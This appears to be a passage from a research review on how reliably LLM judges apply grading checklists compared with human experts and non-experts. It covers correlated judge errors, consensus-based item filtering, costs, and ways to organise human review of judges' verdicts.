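Splitting the instructions into a list without rewriting them did not help. On summaries, the list format lowered alpha from 0.577 to 0.556. On HealthBench, alpha was 0.375 with the original and 0.358 with the list version, a difference that could be chance. The HealthBench results are a weak test of rewriting in general, because the five rewritten criteria covered only 15% of the cases. Opus also belongs to the same family as three of the five judges, which may have made its wording easier for them to agree on.

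### Verifiable and subjective qualities

Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, measured where LLM judges and people disagree. Five models graded 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages, and three people also graded each answer. "Task quality" covered constraints a grader could verify, while the researchers classed the other two qualities as subjective. The first three numeric columns show average Pearson correlations between pairs of graders.

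| Quality | Two judges | Two people | A judge and a person | Estimate for large panels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 | 0.83 |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 | 0.67 |
| Acceptable language | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 | 0.58 |

On task quality, agreement between a judge and a person was 88% as high as agreement between two people. On the subjective qualities, it was 66% and 58% as high, although the judges agreed with one another about as well as people did.

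The last column applies a standard correction for random error to these correlations:

r(panels) = r(judge, person) / √(r(judge, judge) × r(person, person))

It estimates how closely the average grade from a very large panel of judges would follow the average from a very large panel of people, if the members of each panel were interchangeable. On acceptable language, even an unlimited number of such judges would reach only about 0.58, because averaging cannot remove the errors they share. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore warn against treating a panel's consensus as a substitute for human grades. However, only one of the three qualities was verifiable, and some of the judges, such as GPT-4, are old.

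The paper also points out that comparing a judge with the average of three people's grades can make the judge look better than it is. The judge's correlation on task quality rises from 0.418 to 0.519 in this comparison, because an average is less noisy than one person's grade. The judge then seems to beat the human figure of 0.474. A fair test leaves one person out and compares both that person and the judge with the average of the other two. On that test, the judges did slightly worse than the person on task quality and clearly worse on the other two qualities.

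In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) found a similar pattern in newer judges. They tested three inexpensive LLM judges and Jev, a model that returns probabilities for the permitted answers instead of writing text. On all seven sets of texts graded mainly on ordered scales, the judges agreed more with one another than with the human grades. When Jev was confidently wrong, the LLM judges gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected if their errors were independent.

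Part of the gap between LLM judges and people comes from noise in the human grades. On four of the six sets with several raters, the judges were on average at least as close to the human grades as a single rater was to the other raters, although the judges were compared with slightly less noisy grades. Judges that agree more with each other than with people can therefore still be no worse than an additional human rater. On essays by language learners, however, the judges were much further from the human grades, with an average weighted kappa of 0.18, compared with 0.50 for a human rater.

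### Dropping items that judges cannot agree on

Instead of rewriting a contested item, a developer can remove it. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CalibratedRubric*, count how many answers an item gets the same verdict on from every judge, then calculate:

measurability = (1 + answers with unanimous verdicts) / (2 + answers judged)

An item scores 0.80 if its verdicts are unanimous on seven of eight answers, and 0.70 if they are unanimous on six. The strictest setting keeps only items that score at least 0.80. On the legal tasks from JudgmentBench, this setting raised the kappa between the judges' majority verdicts and the human verdicts from 0.604 to 0.743.

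The gain in kappa can come from removing hard items rather than from better judging, because each kappa covers only the items that remain. Consensus was also a weak guide to which items judges would get right, with a correlation of only 0.127 between consensus and agreement with people. The correlations were higher on two sets of financial items (0.589 and 0.558), but the reference verdicts there came from another LLM. The strictest setting also removed more than half of the financial items.

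For the supplement trial, this filter could remove the most important item. If some judges notice that the nurse can identify the placebos and others miss it, the item on blinding will score badly and the filter will drop it. The remaining checklist would produce more consistent grades but pass the unblinded trial. For grading a single protocol, it would be safer to give the contested item to a person. The method also needs at least three judges, and Chen and colleagues found that their judges were still more lenient than people, answering "yes" 56% to 63% of the time, compared with 47% for people.

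### Judges against experts and non-experts in biology

In the RAND report, Dev and colleagues test five LLM judges on a weak model's answers to 48 specialised scientific questions. Three biologists with doctorates had already graded the answers, using a separate checklist of 1 to 22 items for each question. The judges received the same checklists, either whole or one item per call. Dev and colleagues also recruited as graders three research assistants who had taken no more than introductory biology courses. The table gives the average distance from the experts' grade as a share of the marking scale, so lower is better.

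| Grader | Whole list in one call | One item per call |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.120 | 0.144 |
| GPT-4o | 0.131 | 0.146 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.152 | 0.136 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.175 | 0.148 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.263 | 0.155 |
| Non-experts | 0.187 | |

The report recommends a single prompt as the default method. On these questions, however, the single prompt already contained the experts' checklist, so the result is not evidence against checklists. It compares scoring all the checklist items together with scoring them one at a time. The two larger models did slightly better with all the items together, while the three smaller ones did better with one at a time. With only 48 answers, most of these differences could be due to chance, apart from Claude 3.5 Haiku's large gain.

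GPT-4.1 came closer to the experts than the research assistants did. After controlling for differences between individual graders, its lead shrank to 1.5 percentage points and could be due to chance. The models are also two generations old. The study supports using an LLM judge in place of non-experts who have the same expert-written list, but it doesn't show that a judge could replace one of the biologists or write their lists.

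### Cost, time and division of labour

Once a checklist exists, models apply it far more cheaply than people do. Grading the 48 biology answers took each research assistant about four hours and cost $240, while GPT-4.1 took 16 seconds and cost $0.16. Hiring a person at crowdsourcing rates would have cost about $64, still 400 times as much as GPT-4.1. These figures exclude the experts' work on the checklists and on the grades needed to test the judge.

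Research reports take longer to grade. Hwang and colleagues' experts needed 45 to 50 minutes to read and rank three reports, or about $25 at their average pay. Adding separate ratings for coverage, relevance and citations raised the time to 90 minutes. The lawyers in Yang and colleagues' study needed a median of 4.7 minutes to score a document with the checklist and 1.9 minutes to choose between two documents. The three LLM judges that Rao and Callison-Burch tested cost about $2 to $20 for some 5,000 verdicts.

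These differences are a reason to use experts where models are weakest. The simplest arrangement is for experts to write the checklist and a model to apply it, as in the biology study. If a model drafts the checklist, experts can audit it, but the RAND result shows that reading the items is not enough. A better audit would be for an expert to grade a few answers without the checklist and then compare those grades with the checklist's. For example, if an answer proposes an unblinded trial and gets a low mark from the expert but a high one from the checklist, the comparison would show that the checklist lacks an item on blinding.

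People can also check the verdicts, for example by reviewing only those on which three LLM judges split. In *FinResearchBench II*, the LLM panel split on 616 of the 4,052 verdicts, or 15%. The three analysts also split on 371 of these but agreed on the other 245, so an expert could often have settled the disagreement. Another model may be less useful as a tiebreaker. When Rao and Callison-Burch simulated passing Jev's uncertain verdicts to an inexpensive LLM judge, accuracy rose at most 2.7 percentage points above the best single judge.

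This plan saves less human time than one would expect from a 15% rate of split verdicts. If each report has 20 items and splits occur independently, 96% of reports will have at least one split verdict, and the reviewer may have to read most of a long report to settle it.

The reviewer also needs a random sample of unanimous verdicts, because judges often make the same mistake. If the true agreement rate is about 85%, roughly 200 verdicts are enough to estimate it to within 5 percentage points. The sample should cover many reports, since verdicts on the same report tend to be right or wrong together. It should also include extra "yes" verdicts on critical items such as blinding, where a shared mistake would do the most harm.
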